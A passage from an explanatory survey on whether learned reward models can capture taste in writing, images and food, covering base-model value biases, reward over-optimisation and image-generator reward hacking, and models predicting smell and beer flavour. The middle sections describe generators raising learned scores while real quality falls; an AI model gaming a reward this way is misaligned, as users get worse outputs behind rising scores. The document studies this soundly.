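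Some of the numbers may also be wrong. The English results for AceMath and Skywork-Gemma are identical in seven of the eight genres, which suggests that someone copied a row by mistake. The paper also gives 64.5% as the best Chinese result for a generative model, but its own table shows 73.3%. The evidence that writing out reasons greatly improves judgement comes largely from one model, whose scores need checking.

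Results from general-purpose chatbots are further evidence against that claim. Ying and colleagues asked 14 of them to choose the better text, and the chatbots were right 53.9% of the time on average. The best in English, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, scored 68.7% without extended reasoning, while OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Accuracy varied widely by genre, which Ying and colleagues take as a sign that the models learned narrow rules instead of general principles of good writing. Some of this variation is chance. The scores for Chinese poetry run from 18.2% to 90.0%, but most of them are consistent with a set of only 11 poem pairs, so 18.2% means two correct answers. The results for English scripts are harder to attribute to chance. Those percentages are consistent with 23 pairs, and 13 of the 14 chatbots scored below 50%.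 Three of them got only four pairs right, a result that guessing would produce about once in 800 attempts. These chatbots probably share a preference for something in the scripts that the annotators disliked.

A reward model's ability to recognise correct answers seems to help it little with questions of taste. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven reward models that scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on a benchmark of mostly objective tasks. On everyday requests where the better answer is a matter of opinion, they scored between 60.0% and 68.7%. The paper cites an estimate that people labelling preferences agree 70% to 80% of the time, so the best of these models may have had little room to improve.

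### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Reward models trained on the same preference data can still rank answers differently. In 2025, Brian Christian and his colleagues asked two such models from one developer to score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", while the one based on Llama gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom".

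Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this difference with word lists that psychologists use to study values. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, while communion words, such as "friends" and "family", concern relationships. Across ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

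The researchers then traced the difference to the language models underneath. They compared the probability $p$ that Gemma gives a word as its answer with Llama's probability $q$, using the score

$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\ln q-\ln p)$$

The score is positive for words that Llama is more likely to produce and negative for words that Gemma is more likely to produce. If Gemma answered "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 20% of the time, for example, the word would score -0.44. The first part of the formula stops rare words from dominating, so a meaningless fragment could be a hundred times more likely under Llama and still score almost zero if both models almost never produce it. In the actual comparison, "Freedom" scored highest out of more than 85,000 words and fragments, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and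 Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap tended to grow with size.

Preference data reduced the bias but didn't reliably remove it. Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training on 77,000 preference pairs, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With about 100,000 pairs or more from another dataset, the gap largely disappeared. But a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method may have helped preserve the difference.

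These experiments used short answers about values, so extending their results to judgements of quality is an inference. A Llama-based reward model might give higher scores to short stories about heroes who set out alone, and a Gemma-based one to stories about family reunions, even if no annotator had expressed either preference. The bias would be hardest to notice where the preference data contains few relevant examples. Researchers could look for it by training two reward models from different base models on the same choices, then asking people to judge the stories that the two models rank differently.

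The risk is probably greater for food. TasteBench has only 935 pairs of products, far fewer than the 100,000 or so pairs needed to make Llama's and Gemma's judgments similar. If a developer trained a large language model on so few tasting results, its judgments about food would still come mostly from its earlier training text.

### Comparing these results with food

The best models do about as well as one person in three of these fields, although the accuracies themselves are very different:

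| What the model judges | What it has to match | Best model | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 images | Rankings by ten annotators | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Graphic design | Majority of five designers | 61.1% | about 60% |
| Plant-based food | Average of a tasting panel | 66.1% | 65.0% |

Accuracy is higher for food than for design, probably because the designers were harder to predict and not because food is easier to judge. The model sees the whole design but never tastes the food. However, the food model had to match the average of a large panel, which is more stable than the majority of five people. The TasteBench ensemble covers about half the distance from guessing to its reliability ceiling. The trained design model covers about 40% if we take 76.7% as the ceiling.

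The difficulty of the pairs matters just as much. In HPD v2, two annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, but on only 61.6% between FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP. They agreed on 78.1% of pairs across all nine generators and the photographs, and on 65% among the four best generators. An image model that reaches 85% accuracy does so partly because many pairs contain one obviously worse picture. On TasteBench, which includes close pairs, two tasters agreed only 54.7% of the time, slightly less than two designers did. WritingPreferenceBench, by contrast, leaves out pairs with similar scores.

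Models also do poorly on designs that they can see in full, so low accuracy on food doesn't by itself show that missing flavour is the problem. The similar results don't show that flavour is unimportant either, because the food models may be limited by what the labels leave out, and the design models by having only ten designers' rankings to learn from. The tasters were also judging similarity to meat or dairy, which may be easier to infer from a label than how much people will enjoy the food.

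The largest difference is in the amount of data. HPSv3 learned from about 1.5 million comparisons, and the small models in TasteBench from 215 foods. More tastings might improve predictions considerably before the description limits further improvement, but tastings would be slower to collect than image comparisons. In the two sample records that Ma and colleagues print, annotators took an average of six and ten seconds to compare a pair of images, and tasting two foods would take longer.

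## What happens when a generator is trained on a learned taste score

A reward model can rank almost every pair of existing dishes correctly and still ruin the food if a developer trains a recipe generator to raise its score. Suppose people compare soups with 4 to 8 grams of salt per litre and always prefer the saltier one. A model that scores soups by their salt content then has a pairwise accuracy of 100%. Now suppose that average liking on the nine-point scale depends on the salt content $s$ like this:

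$$7-\frac{(s-9)^2}{8}$$

A generator that starts at 4 grams and adds salt to raise the score will at first improve the soup, raising people's rating from 3.9 points to 7 at 9 grams. After that, each extra gram raises the score and makes the soup worse. At 15 grams people give it 2.5, less than they gave the blandest soup in the data. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while people's actual preference levels off or falls. The accuracy test did not detect this because it used only soups from the original range, and the generator had moved outside that range.

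### How selection favours errors

Random errors cause a milder problem. Suppose a model's score for each recipe is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both have a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 100 recipes will score about 3.5 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 points above average. The rest is error, because recipes that the model overrates are more likely to come first.

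Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error. The share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If this were the only kind of error, choosing from more recipes would always improve the result, though quality would rise by less than the score. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the outputs become more extreme, as they do with the salt.

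### A large model in place of the human judge

To find when quality starts to fall, researchers need judgements of outputs from many stages of training, and human judges are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) in their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers. The team trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then used the smaller models to improve a chatbot's answers and checked the results with the large one.

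They improved the answers in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the answers from the chatbot's original ones. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000.

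With both methods, the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$, the gain followed the formula

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and back to zero at twice that distance, where a randomly chosen answer would do as well. The team chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

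Larger reward models and more data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not help. Penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original answers had about the same effect as stopping training early, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

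Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the number of comparisons limits the possible improvement. In their theoretical model, the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers' quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given request. The limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above average. If $p$ is 1 and $K$ is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%. The proof assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about any others, but reward models are useful because they generalise to answers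 that were never compared.

Their experiment nevertheless showed similar diminishing returns. The team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and one based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The slowdown is therefore more certain than its exact form. The pattern also held when the team added noise that reversed about a third of the judge's choices.

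Neither study used human judges, so "true" quality in both means a larger network's score. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured show what happens when one network's score is used in place of another's. Image generators provide some evidence on how soon people would notice a decline, which neither study measured.

### Image generators trained on preference scores

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several scores, including HPS v2, the model trained on crowd preferences that favours bright, detailed pictures. Training on HPS v2 produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and the pictures matched their prompts less well. With the smaller version of Janus-Pro, the team's quality measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. Training on an object detector,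 which checks whether the requested objects are present, produced simple scenes with the object in the middle.

Whichever score it was trained on, the generator also produced malformed objects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one as malformed and the other as sound. ImageReward, the best of the existing models, scored the sound image higher in 68% of pairs. HPS v2 did so in 108 pairs (53%), which is close to chance, so training a generator on it did little to discourage malformed objects.

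The team then added a score for detecting malformed images, which it had developed from about 200 examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated pictures from the larger, 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro after different kinds of training:

| What the generator was trained on | Match to prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | .434 | .547 | .553 |
| HPS v2 | .416 | .475 | .653 |
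| HPS v2 and object detector | .478 | .570 | .676 |
| HPS v2 and malformation score | .426 | .661 | .582 |

Training on HPS v2 alone made the pictures more beautiful but less realistic. The malformation score more than reversed the loss of realism but removed most of the gain in beauty. But training the smaller Janus-Pro on HPS v2 raised its realism from .355 to .452, so the effect on realism depends on the generator as well as the score. GPT-4o may have biases, and people might rank these pictures differently.

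Newer reward models still have this problem. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that standard image reward models overemphasise bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. It gives an example of an image that HPSv3 scores highly even though it violates its prompt.

Developers now try to correct such biases during training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes between images from more than 100 generators. Its developers randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images, which makes those properties less useful for predicting the votes. They evidently did not expect the model's score to be enough by itself, because they combined it with separate checks for missing and unwanted content and a penalty for tricks they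 had seen generators use to raise their scores.

### Whether averaging several scores helps

Training on the average of several scores should help if the scores have different errors. Suppose half of each model's error variance is common to all the models and half is its own. With nine models, averaging leaves the common half alone and divides the other half by nine, so the total falls to

$$0.5+\frac{0.5}{9}=0.56$$

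of its original size. HPS v2's liking for bright pictures and PickScore's for dim ones should partly cancel out. A failure to notice extra limbs, which the models share, would remain.

Shen and colleagues tested this on two inpainting generators. For each prompt, a generator filled in the missing part of a picture in 16 ways, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. The team then trained the generator directly on these pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. For the combined version, they averaged the rankings of all nine reward models. GPT-4 rated the results on one of the two benchmarks as follows:

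| Reward model that picked the pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None (no preference training) | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPS v2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Average ranking of all nine | 82.2 | 84.6 |

The average was never the best choice in this table, but it came close for both generators, while each single model suited only one. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, so HPS v2 made them garish, while PickScore toned them down. FLUX.1 Fill's were plain, and HPS v2 made them livelier. A developer who doesn't know which bias would improve a generator's pictures would be safer with the average.

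Shen and colleagues also increased the amount of training data that HPS v2 selected. Four reward models, including HPS v2, gave the generator's output increasingly high scores, but GPT-4's ratings fell significantly in the later stages. If GPT-4's ratings were accurate, checking a generator with other reward models can miss over-optimisation, because reward models share some biases.

The team had 30 volunteers judge the generators blind. The volunteers preferred the version of FLUX.1 Fill trained on the average ranking in 45% of comparisons, preferred the original in 15%, and called the other 40% ties. For BrushNet, the figures were 40%, 17% and 43%. This is good evidence that moderate training on learned scores can produce pictures that people like more. But the volunteers did not compare generators trained on the average with ones trained on HPS v2 or PickScore alone, so the evidence for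 averaging comes only from automatic scores and GPT-4.

### Why outputs become more alike

Preference training can reduce variety even when the score has no errors. Reinforcement learning usually balances a high score against a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The best balance, which Aouad and colleagues used as an idealised form of reinforcement learning, changes the probability of each output $y$ according to

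$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose a generator draws half its portraits in a photographic style and half as line drawings, and people choose the photographic style 58% of the time. The score gap is 0.32, the same as for the two dishes in the earlier example. With $\beta=1$, the trained generator uses the photographic style 58% of the time, which matches people's choices. With $\beta=5$ it does so 83% of the time, and with $\beta=10$, 96%. The score correctly ranks the more popular style higher, but with $\beta=10$ people who prefer line drawings get one only 4% of the time.

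The same calculation applies to writing. If a chatbot opens 60% of its ghost stories with a storm, and readers choose the storm in 55% of comparisons because it feels familiar, then training with $\beta=10$ would raise the share of storm openings to 92%. Readers who compare two stories at a time may not object, since they don't know that the previous hundred stories also began with a storm. A score that rates each story separately can't penalise this repetition, however many readers' choices it is trained on.

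Training on a learned taste score can also push a generator away from common choices. The labels in WritingPreferenceBench reward originality, so a model trained on them might favour a less common opening. Developers can also reward variety directly. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a language model that expands short image prompts into detailed ones. The image company Krea trained it to encourage creative variation as well as image quality.

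We would need data on writers' and readers' habits to say which effect is stronger. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) claims that creative writing by language models has stagnated because general measures can't capture taste, but it offers no measurements. The experiment with idea generators for two PhD students measured how much the students liked each idea, but not how varied the ideas were.

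### FLUX.1 Krea's deliberate taste

Krea has blamed the uniform look of AI images partly on broad preference data. Krea and Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX generators, released FLUX.1 Krea on 31 July 2025 (The Decoder, *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*). The model was meant to avoid the "AI look", which includes waxy skin, heavily blurred backgrounds and excessive brightness.

Krea's explanation, quoted in the blog post, has three parts. Developers concentrated on measurable faults, such as extra fingers, and neglected style. Many also selected training pictures with the same automatic beauty scorer, LAION Aesthetics, which Krea found was biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Finally, developers combined the preferences of people with different tastes. Krea's example is one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist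 drawings. A generator trained on both users' preferences would not lean far enough towards either style to satisfy either user.

This is the same problem as the medium-sweet drink that nobody ordered, except that an image generator can make a separate picture for each user. Krea considers large, varied datasets useful for spelling, anatomy and following instructions, where there is a right answer, but harmful for style.

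For FLUX.1 Krea, Krea therefore chose a particular style and collected data to match. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the company found that fewer than a million carefully selected images worked better than larger, mixed collections, and that public preference datasets often introduced symmetrical compositions, soft textures and blandness.

These are the developer's own findings, and there is little published evidence that the method works. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* says that people liked the model about as much as the company's closed model FLUX1.1 pro, and more than earlier open models, but it gives no figures. If that is right, the model lost little general popularity by having a deliberate style. The comparison doesn't show that the narrower preference data was responsible, because Black Forest Labs also supplied a base model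 designed for this kind of fine-tuning.

The blog post includes a small outside comparison in which its author had Claude describe three photographs, then gave the descriptions to FLUX.1 Krea and OpenAI's image generator. He found OpenAI's cat picture more correct but preferred Krea's. For the other two photographs, he saw the AI look only in OpenAI's versions. He knew which model had made each picture, and three comparisons are too few to support a general conclusion.

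A proper test would train two copies of one base model on equal numbers of choices, one using choices from a broad crowd and the other using choices from people with a shared taste. Both groups would then compare the results blind. If Krea is right, the people with a shared taste should strongly prefer their own version, while the crowd should have little or no preference for its own.

One deliberate style would still leave many users without the style they want. Krea aimed for a wide range of styles in Krea 2 and gave users ways to choose among them, such as supplying a picture in a style they like. Lee and colleagues at Krea write that automatic filters can reject deliberate motion blur as poor quality, so they used quality scores only to remove extremely bad pictures. They also excluded AI-generated images from the model's initial training because they found that even a small proportion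 biased its output. They say Krea 2 ranks in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis text-to-image leaderboard, though a high rank doesn't show how varied its pictures are.

### What would follow for recipes

A recipe generator trained on readers' ratings could raise its score without improving the food. "Roast the carrots until glossy and caramelised" sounds better than "roast the carrots for 40 minutes", but both may describe the same carrots. Training on ratings from people who tasted the food would remove the reward for appealing words that don't affect the taste, if the model had enough tastings to learn which words those were.

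A generator could also add details that the reward model's training labels don't cover, such as a fermentation time in a yogurt recipe. The reward model would then have no basis for scoring the right time above a wrong one. Averaging several reward models wouldn't help if they had all learned from the same kind of labels, because they would probably make the same errors, as the language models did in the smell tests.

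Over-optimisation would also be harder to notice in food than in pictures. Anyone can see that an image is garish, but somebody has to cook and taste a soup to discover that it is oversalted. The same applies to the choices of the small model trained on FlavourBench's ingredient map.

Researchers could test the effect of this training directly by saving copies of a recipe generator at several stages, cooking a random sample of recipes from each, and having people taste the dishes blind. If tasters preferred the later version's dishes 60% of the time, the researchers would need roughly 200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 200 more for each additional stage, and more still if several tasters shared the same dishes.

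The tastings would be most useful if they included the recipes the generator had come to favour. In the soup example, thousands more comparisons between 4 and 8 grams of salt would leave the reward model just as wrong about 15 grams. A few tastings of soups with 10 to 15 grams would reveal the error, and the developer could retrain the model before the generator added more salt.

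## Laboratory measurement: molecules, sensors and texture machines

A recipe that calls for seasoning "to taste" doesn't specify how much salt the soup contains, but a laboratory can measure it. Instruments can also measure the acidity of a yogurt, the aroma compounds in a beer and the force needed to crush a biscuit. If a model that reads labels is limited by missing details, such measurements should improve its predictions. But they help only if they track what people perceive, and if enough people have rated the food to show which measurements matter.

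### Predicting the smell of one molecule

It is hard to predict an odour from a molecule's structure, because similar molecules can smell different and dissimilar ones can smell alike. In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) trained a graph neural network to make this prediction, using about 5,000 molecules labelled in flavour and fragrance databases with words such as "creamy" and "grassy". The network starts with a short description of each atom and bond, updates each atom's description using those of its neighbours, and combines the results into 256 numbers. These numbers give the molecule's position on the Principal Odor Map, where molecules that smell alike should lie close together. A final layer predicts which words describe the smell.

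To test it, the team bought 400 molecules that the network had not seen. At least 15 trained panellists smelled them and rated how well each of 55 words applied. The team discarded 77 samples, mostly because they smelled too faint or were contaminated. For 53% of the remaining 323, the network came closer to the panel's average than the median panellist did. The difference from 50% could be due to chance, so the result suggests that the network, using only a molecule's structure, describes its smell about as well as one trained person. An older method beat the median panellist on only 41% of the molecules.

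The network did best on smells with a clear chemical cause, such as garlic, which usually comes from sulphur compounds. It did worst on musk, which at least five different families of molecule can produce.

A chemical name, like an ingredient list, can leave out what causes a smell. The team analysed 50 of its samples in detail and found that impurities caused the smell in 15 of them. For example, the panel had described one sample as buttery, but the smell came from traces of diacetyl, not from the molecule named on the bottle. The 50 samples included many suspicious ones, and the team estimates that about 31% of the whole set had significant contamination.

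The map also has no input for concentration, which can change a smell's character as well as its strength. It predicts the average person's perception, not an individual's. The panellists described smells without saying how much they liked them. Several of the researchers have since joined, and own part of, Osmo, a company commercialising the technology.

### Sorting molecules into basic tastes

In 2025, Zimmermann and colleagues published FART (Flavor Analysis and Recognition Transformer), a language model for chemistry. It takes a molecule's structure, written as a line of characters, and classifies the molecule as sweet, bitter, sour, umami or undefined. Thomas and colleagues measured its accuracy at 89.4% on 2,254 molecules that it had not trained on.

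FART's score is less impressive than it sounds because 65% of the test molecules were sweet, so a program that always answered "sweet" would score 65%. An older method that uses a checklist of molecular fragments scored 89.9%. FART identified only two of the six umami molecules, but six is too few for a reliable estimate of how well it detects umami.

The categories leave out much of what a cook needs to know, including whether something is salty and how strong it tastes. Table sugar and sucralose both count as sweet, although sucralose is hundreds of times sweeter.

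### From molecules to mixtures

Food contains many molecules. *How the evolution of air breathing shaped hippocampal function* explains that people can pick out the separate smells in some odour mixtures but perceive only the blend in others.

Researchers have started to extend the odour map to mixtures. POMMix, a model from 2025, combines the map's descriptions of single molecules into a description of the whole mixture and predicts how similar two mixtures smell. Makri and colleagues report that its predictions correlate at .779 with people's similarity ratings, and so account for about 61% of the variation in those ratings. Specialised models can therefore learn a good deal about mixtures, although language models did little better than guessing on them.

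More elaborate ways of combining molecules don't always work better, though. Thomas and colleagues cite the results of an open competition on odour mixtures, published in December 2025, as evidence that simple weighted averages hold up better when the human ratings are noisy. The mixtures in Makri and colleagues' test had 2 to 10 molecules, whereas beer contains thousands of flavour compounds.

### Matrix effects

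Food scientists call the food around an ingredient its matrix, and a matrix effect is a change the matrix causes in how the ingredient tastes. In beer, for example, alcohol changes how easily aroma compounds escape and reach the nose. Iron may bind the hop acids that make beer bitter. Sweetness and bitterness also appear to mask each other, so the same amount of hops tastes milder in a sweeter beer.

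Matrix effects cause trouble for any model that adds up the contributions of separate ingredients. Take four lemonades, made with a little or a lot of sugar and a little or a lot of lemon. People rate the two balanced ones 7 and the other two 5. An additive model gives sugar a score $f$ and lemon a score $g$, and whatever those scores are,

$$[f(\text{high})+g(\text{high})]+[f(\text{low})+g(\text{low})]=[f(\text{high})+g(\text{low})]+[f(\text{low})+g(\text{high})]$$

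The two balanced drinks have the same total as the two unbalanced ones, so the model can't score both balanced drinks above both unbalanced ones. Knowing for certain that sugar is sweet and lemon juice is sour doesn't help. The model needs a term for how the two combine, and enough rated lemonades to learn it.

### Better molecule models, the same food rankings

TasteBench includes an experiment on whether better knowledge of single molecules leads to better predictions about food. Thomas and colleagues used three encoders, networks that turn a molecule into a list of numbers. They measured how accurately each encoder classified the taste of single molecules, then used its numbers to help rank plant-based foods by similarity to meat or dairy:

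| Encoder | Accuracy on single molecules | Accuracy on food pairs, Bradley-Terry model | Accuracy on food pairs, Bradley-Terry with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network trained by the team | .904 | .617 | .673 |
| FART | .894 | .610 | .683 |
| ChemBERTa-2 | .842 | .640 | .684 |

ChemBERTa-2 was significantly worse than the others on molecules. Its food rankings were nominally the best, but the differences between the food rankings are well within the margin of error. The researchers infer that classifying single molecules reveals little about the interactions between compounds that matter in a finished product.

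Matrix effects are a plausible explanation, because the method was unlikely to capture them. It averaged the numbers for each ingredient's compounds, giving more weight to higher concentrations, and then averaged the results for the top three ingredients on the label. The Bradley-Terry model computed a weighted sum of those averages. One of the other models the team tried can represent interactions, but the choice of encoder made no clear difference with that model either, perhaps because 215 foods are too few to learn interactions from.

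The experiment has other weaknesses that could produce the same result. The team took the compounds from a database of what each ingredient typically contains instead of measuring them in the foods, so the method could not register changes caused by processing or cooking. Using only the top three ingredients also tends to leave out salt, spices and flavourings, which matter a lot even in small amounts. Adding the compounds brought no detectable benefit, and the Bradley-Terry model's best score fell from .641 to .618. If the compounds contribute so little, improving the encoder can't change much.

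The result is therefore good evidence against the shortcut of looking up an ingredient's molecules and averaging them, but we can infer little from it about what a model could learn from the food's own measured chemistry.

### The chemistry of 250 beers

Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues, in *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning* (2024), bought 250 Belgian beers in 22 styles and measured 226 chemical properties of each, including alcohol, sugars, acidity, protein and more than 200 flavour compounds.

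The researchers had two sources of human judgement. One was a panel of 16 trained tasters, chosen from 30 volunteers by triangle tests, who rated 50 attributes and overall appreciation. The tasters drank from black glasses at a controlled temperature, without knowing which beer they had. The other source was about 181,000 reviews from RateBeer, a website owned by the brewer AB InBev, which also employed some of the researchers. The reviewers knew what they were drinking and had chosen it themselves. The team adjusted for reviewers who give everything high scores, then averaged the scores for each beer.

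The researchers trained ten kinds of model on 175 of the beers and tested them on the other 75. The best kind overall was gradient boosting, which adds the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. A tree can represent an interaction, for instance by treating lactic acid differently in beers with a lot of sugar. The researchers evaluated the models by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the test beers' scores that a model accounts for. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and predicting the average for every beer gives about 0.

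For the reviewers' appreciation, gradient boosting reached an $R^2$ of .67. For the trained panel's appreciation it reached only .09. These figures correspond to correlations of about .82 and .30. If scores and predictions follow a normal distribution, a correlation of $\rho$ gives a pairwise accuracy of

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

or about 80% for the reviewers and 60% for the panel.

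The researchers suggest that averaging over so many reviews removed noise that remained in the panel's scores. That must be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Even if a single taster's reliability were only .077, as in the NECTAR tastings, the average of 16 tasters would have a reliability of about .57, so a perfect model could reach an $R^2$ of the same size. The panel also tasted only one style of beer per session, so its members may have judged each beer against others of its style. That would remove from their scores the large differences between styles that make the reviewers easier to predict.

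Reviewers gave very low scores to beers with little or no alcohol, for example, and tended to mark down lagers. A model can recognise both from their chemistry, so some of the .67 comes from predicting what beer enthusiasts think of whole categories. The reviewers' appreciation scores had a correlation of just .29 with the panel's. Price had a correlation of .49 with the reviewers' scores but only .19 with the panel's. An expensive strong ale may have earned part of its score from reviewers through its reputation, in which case the model would learn the chemistry of beers with good reputations.

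Perception was easier to predict than appreciation, at least when it depends largely on one measured quantity. The correlation was .82 between the panel's alcohol ratings and the measured alcohol, and .68 between its bitterness ratings and the main bitter acids from hops. Aromas were harder to predict. A compound that smells of roses by itself correlated only weakly with how floral the beers smelled, as one would expect if other compounds alter its effect.

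### Beers altered on the model's advice

Because the reviewers' scores mix flavour with reputation, the team needed a blind tasting to show that the model had learned about flavour. They added the compounds that mattered most to the model's predictions, along with related ones, to a blond beer. These included lactic acid, glycerol, alcohol and ethyl acetate, which smells fruity. Tasters compared the altered and original beers side by side in dark glasses and picked the one they preferred.

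The tasters preferred the altered beer significantly more often. The same happened when the team left the alcohol out of the mixture, and again with an alcohol-free beer. The tasters also noticed more body, sweetness and fruity flavour.

Schreurs and colleagues report 20 or 13 judgements per test. To pass their significance test, at least 15 of 20 or 11 of 13 tasters had to choose the altered beer, so the preference was strong even though the groups were small. The tasters could not have been responding to price or a famous label, so the altered beers are better evidence that a model can learn something useful about flavour from chemistry than the $R^2$ of .67 is.

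The tests compared the altered beer only with the original, so they don't show how good the model's advice was compared with a brewer's. Drinkers might also have preferred a beer with some other fruity, sweet mixture. The paper's account of what the team did is also inconsistent. According to the results section, they raised the compounds to the level of the top 5% of beers in the style, but according to the methods section, they raised them to the style's average. The compounds listed for one of the additions also differ between the two sections.

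The team could not have used the model to decide when to stop adding a compound, because its predictions stay level as the concentration keeps rising. In reality, too much ethyl acetate smells of nail polish. All 250 beers were good enough to sell, so the training data had no examples of this kind of excess. A generator that used this model as its reward would not be penalized for excess, so it could keep adding a compound, as the soup generator did with salt.

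### Why beer worked

The beer study is the strongest evidence that models can learn what food tastes like. Whether they can do the same for other foods may depend on which features of the study those foods could share.

The team measured the finished drink instead of looking up its ingredients. Many beers list the same water, malt, hops and yeast but taste very different because of the malt and hop varieties, the yeast strain and the brewing. The label omits these details, but measuring the drink captured their effects. All the products were also beers, so the matrix varied much less than it does between milk, sausages and ice cream.

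The number of ratings also mattered. RateBeer had an average of 922 reviews per beer before the team removed unsuitable ones, so the average scores had little noise. The number of beers was more limiting. The 231 inputs form 26,565 possible pairs, and a linear regression that included these interactions fitted the 175 training beers perfectly but failed badly on new ones. A version that penalises unnecessary terms did nearly as well as gradient boosting across the reviewers' various scores, with an $R^2$ of .64 against .69.

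Finally, beer is a liquid, so the researchers could add compounds to a bottle 30 minutes before the tasting. A sausage maker who learns that people want more tenderness can't add it to a finished sausage.

A similar approach should work for wine, juice and sauces if someone collects the ratings. It may work for some solid foods too, since Schreurs and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradient boosting also best predicted the flavour of tomatoes and blueberries and how much people liked them.

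### Sensors that recognise a substance

Electronic noses and tongues are cheaper and faster than the instruments that analysed the beers. They contain several sensors that each respond to many chemicals, and a model learns to recognise the pattern of responses. SmellNet, a dataset that Feng and colleagues published in 2026, has 180,000 time steps of sensor readings from 50 substances, and the task is to identify the substance from the readings.

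Identifying a beer is a different problem from predicting whether people will like it. *Mining Feature of Data Fusion in the Classification of Beer Flavor Information*, a 2017 study, combined an electronic tongue and an electronic nose to tell beers apart, and lists quality control, storage and authenticity checks as uses. Any stable difference between beers is enough for these purposes, even one that no drinker can taste, so a sensor could identify every beer correctly without providing any information about which ones people prefer.

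A sensor can also miss differences that people notice. Some sulphur compounds from hops affect the flavour of beer at concentrations so low that even Schreurs and colleagues' laboratory had no practical way to measure them in 250 beers.

Some studies go beyond identification and predict how strongly people perceive an attribute. *Evolutionary Optimisation of Beer Organoleptic Properties* describes a study in which a robot poured beers and a model predicted the intensity of their sensory attributes from colour and foam. Colour can help predict flavour because roasted malt makes beer both darker and maltier, but a model relying on that link would misjudge a pale beer with added malt flavouring.

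To predict liking, a model needs sensor readings and people's ratings of the same samples. Developers could build a reward model that takes sensor readings as input, but they couldn't train it on a dataset of substance names.

### What two-bite compression measures

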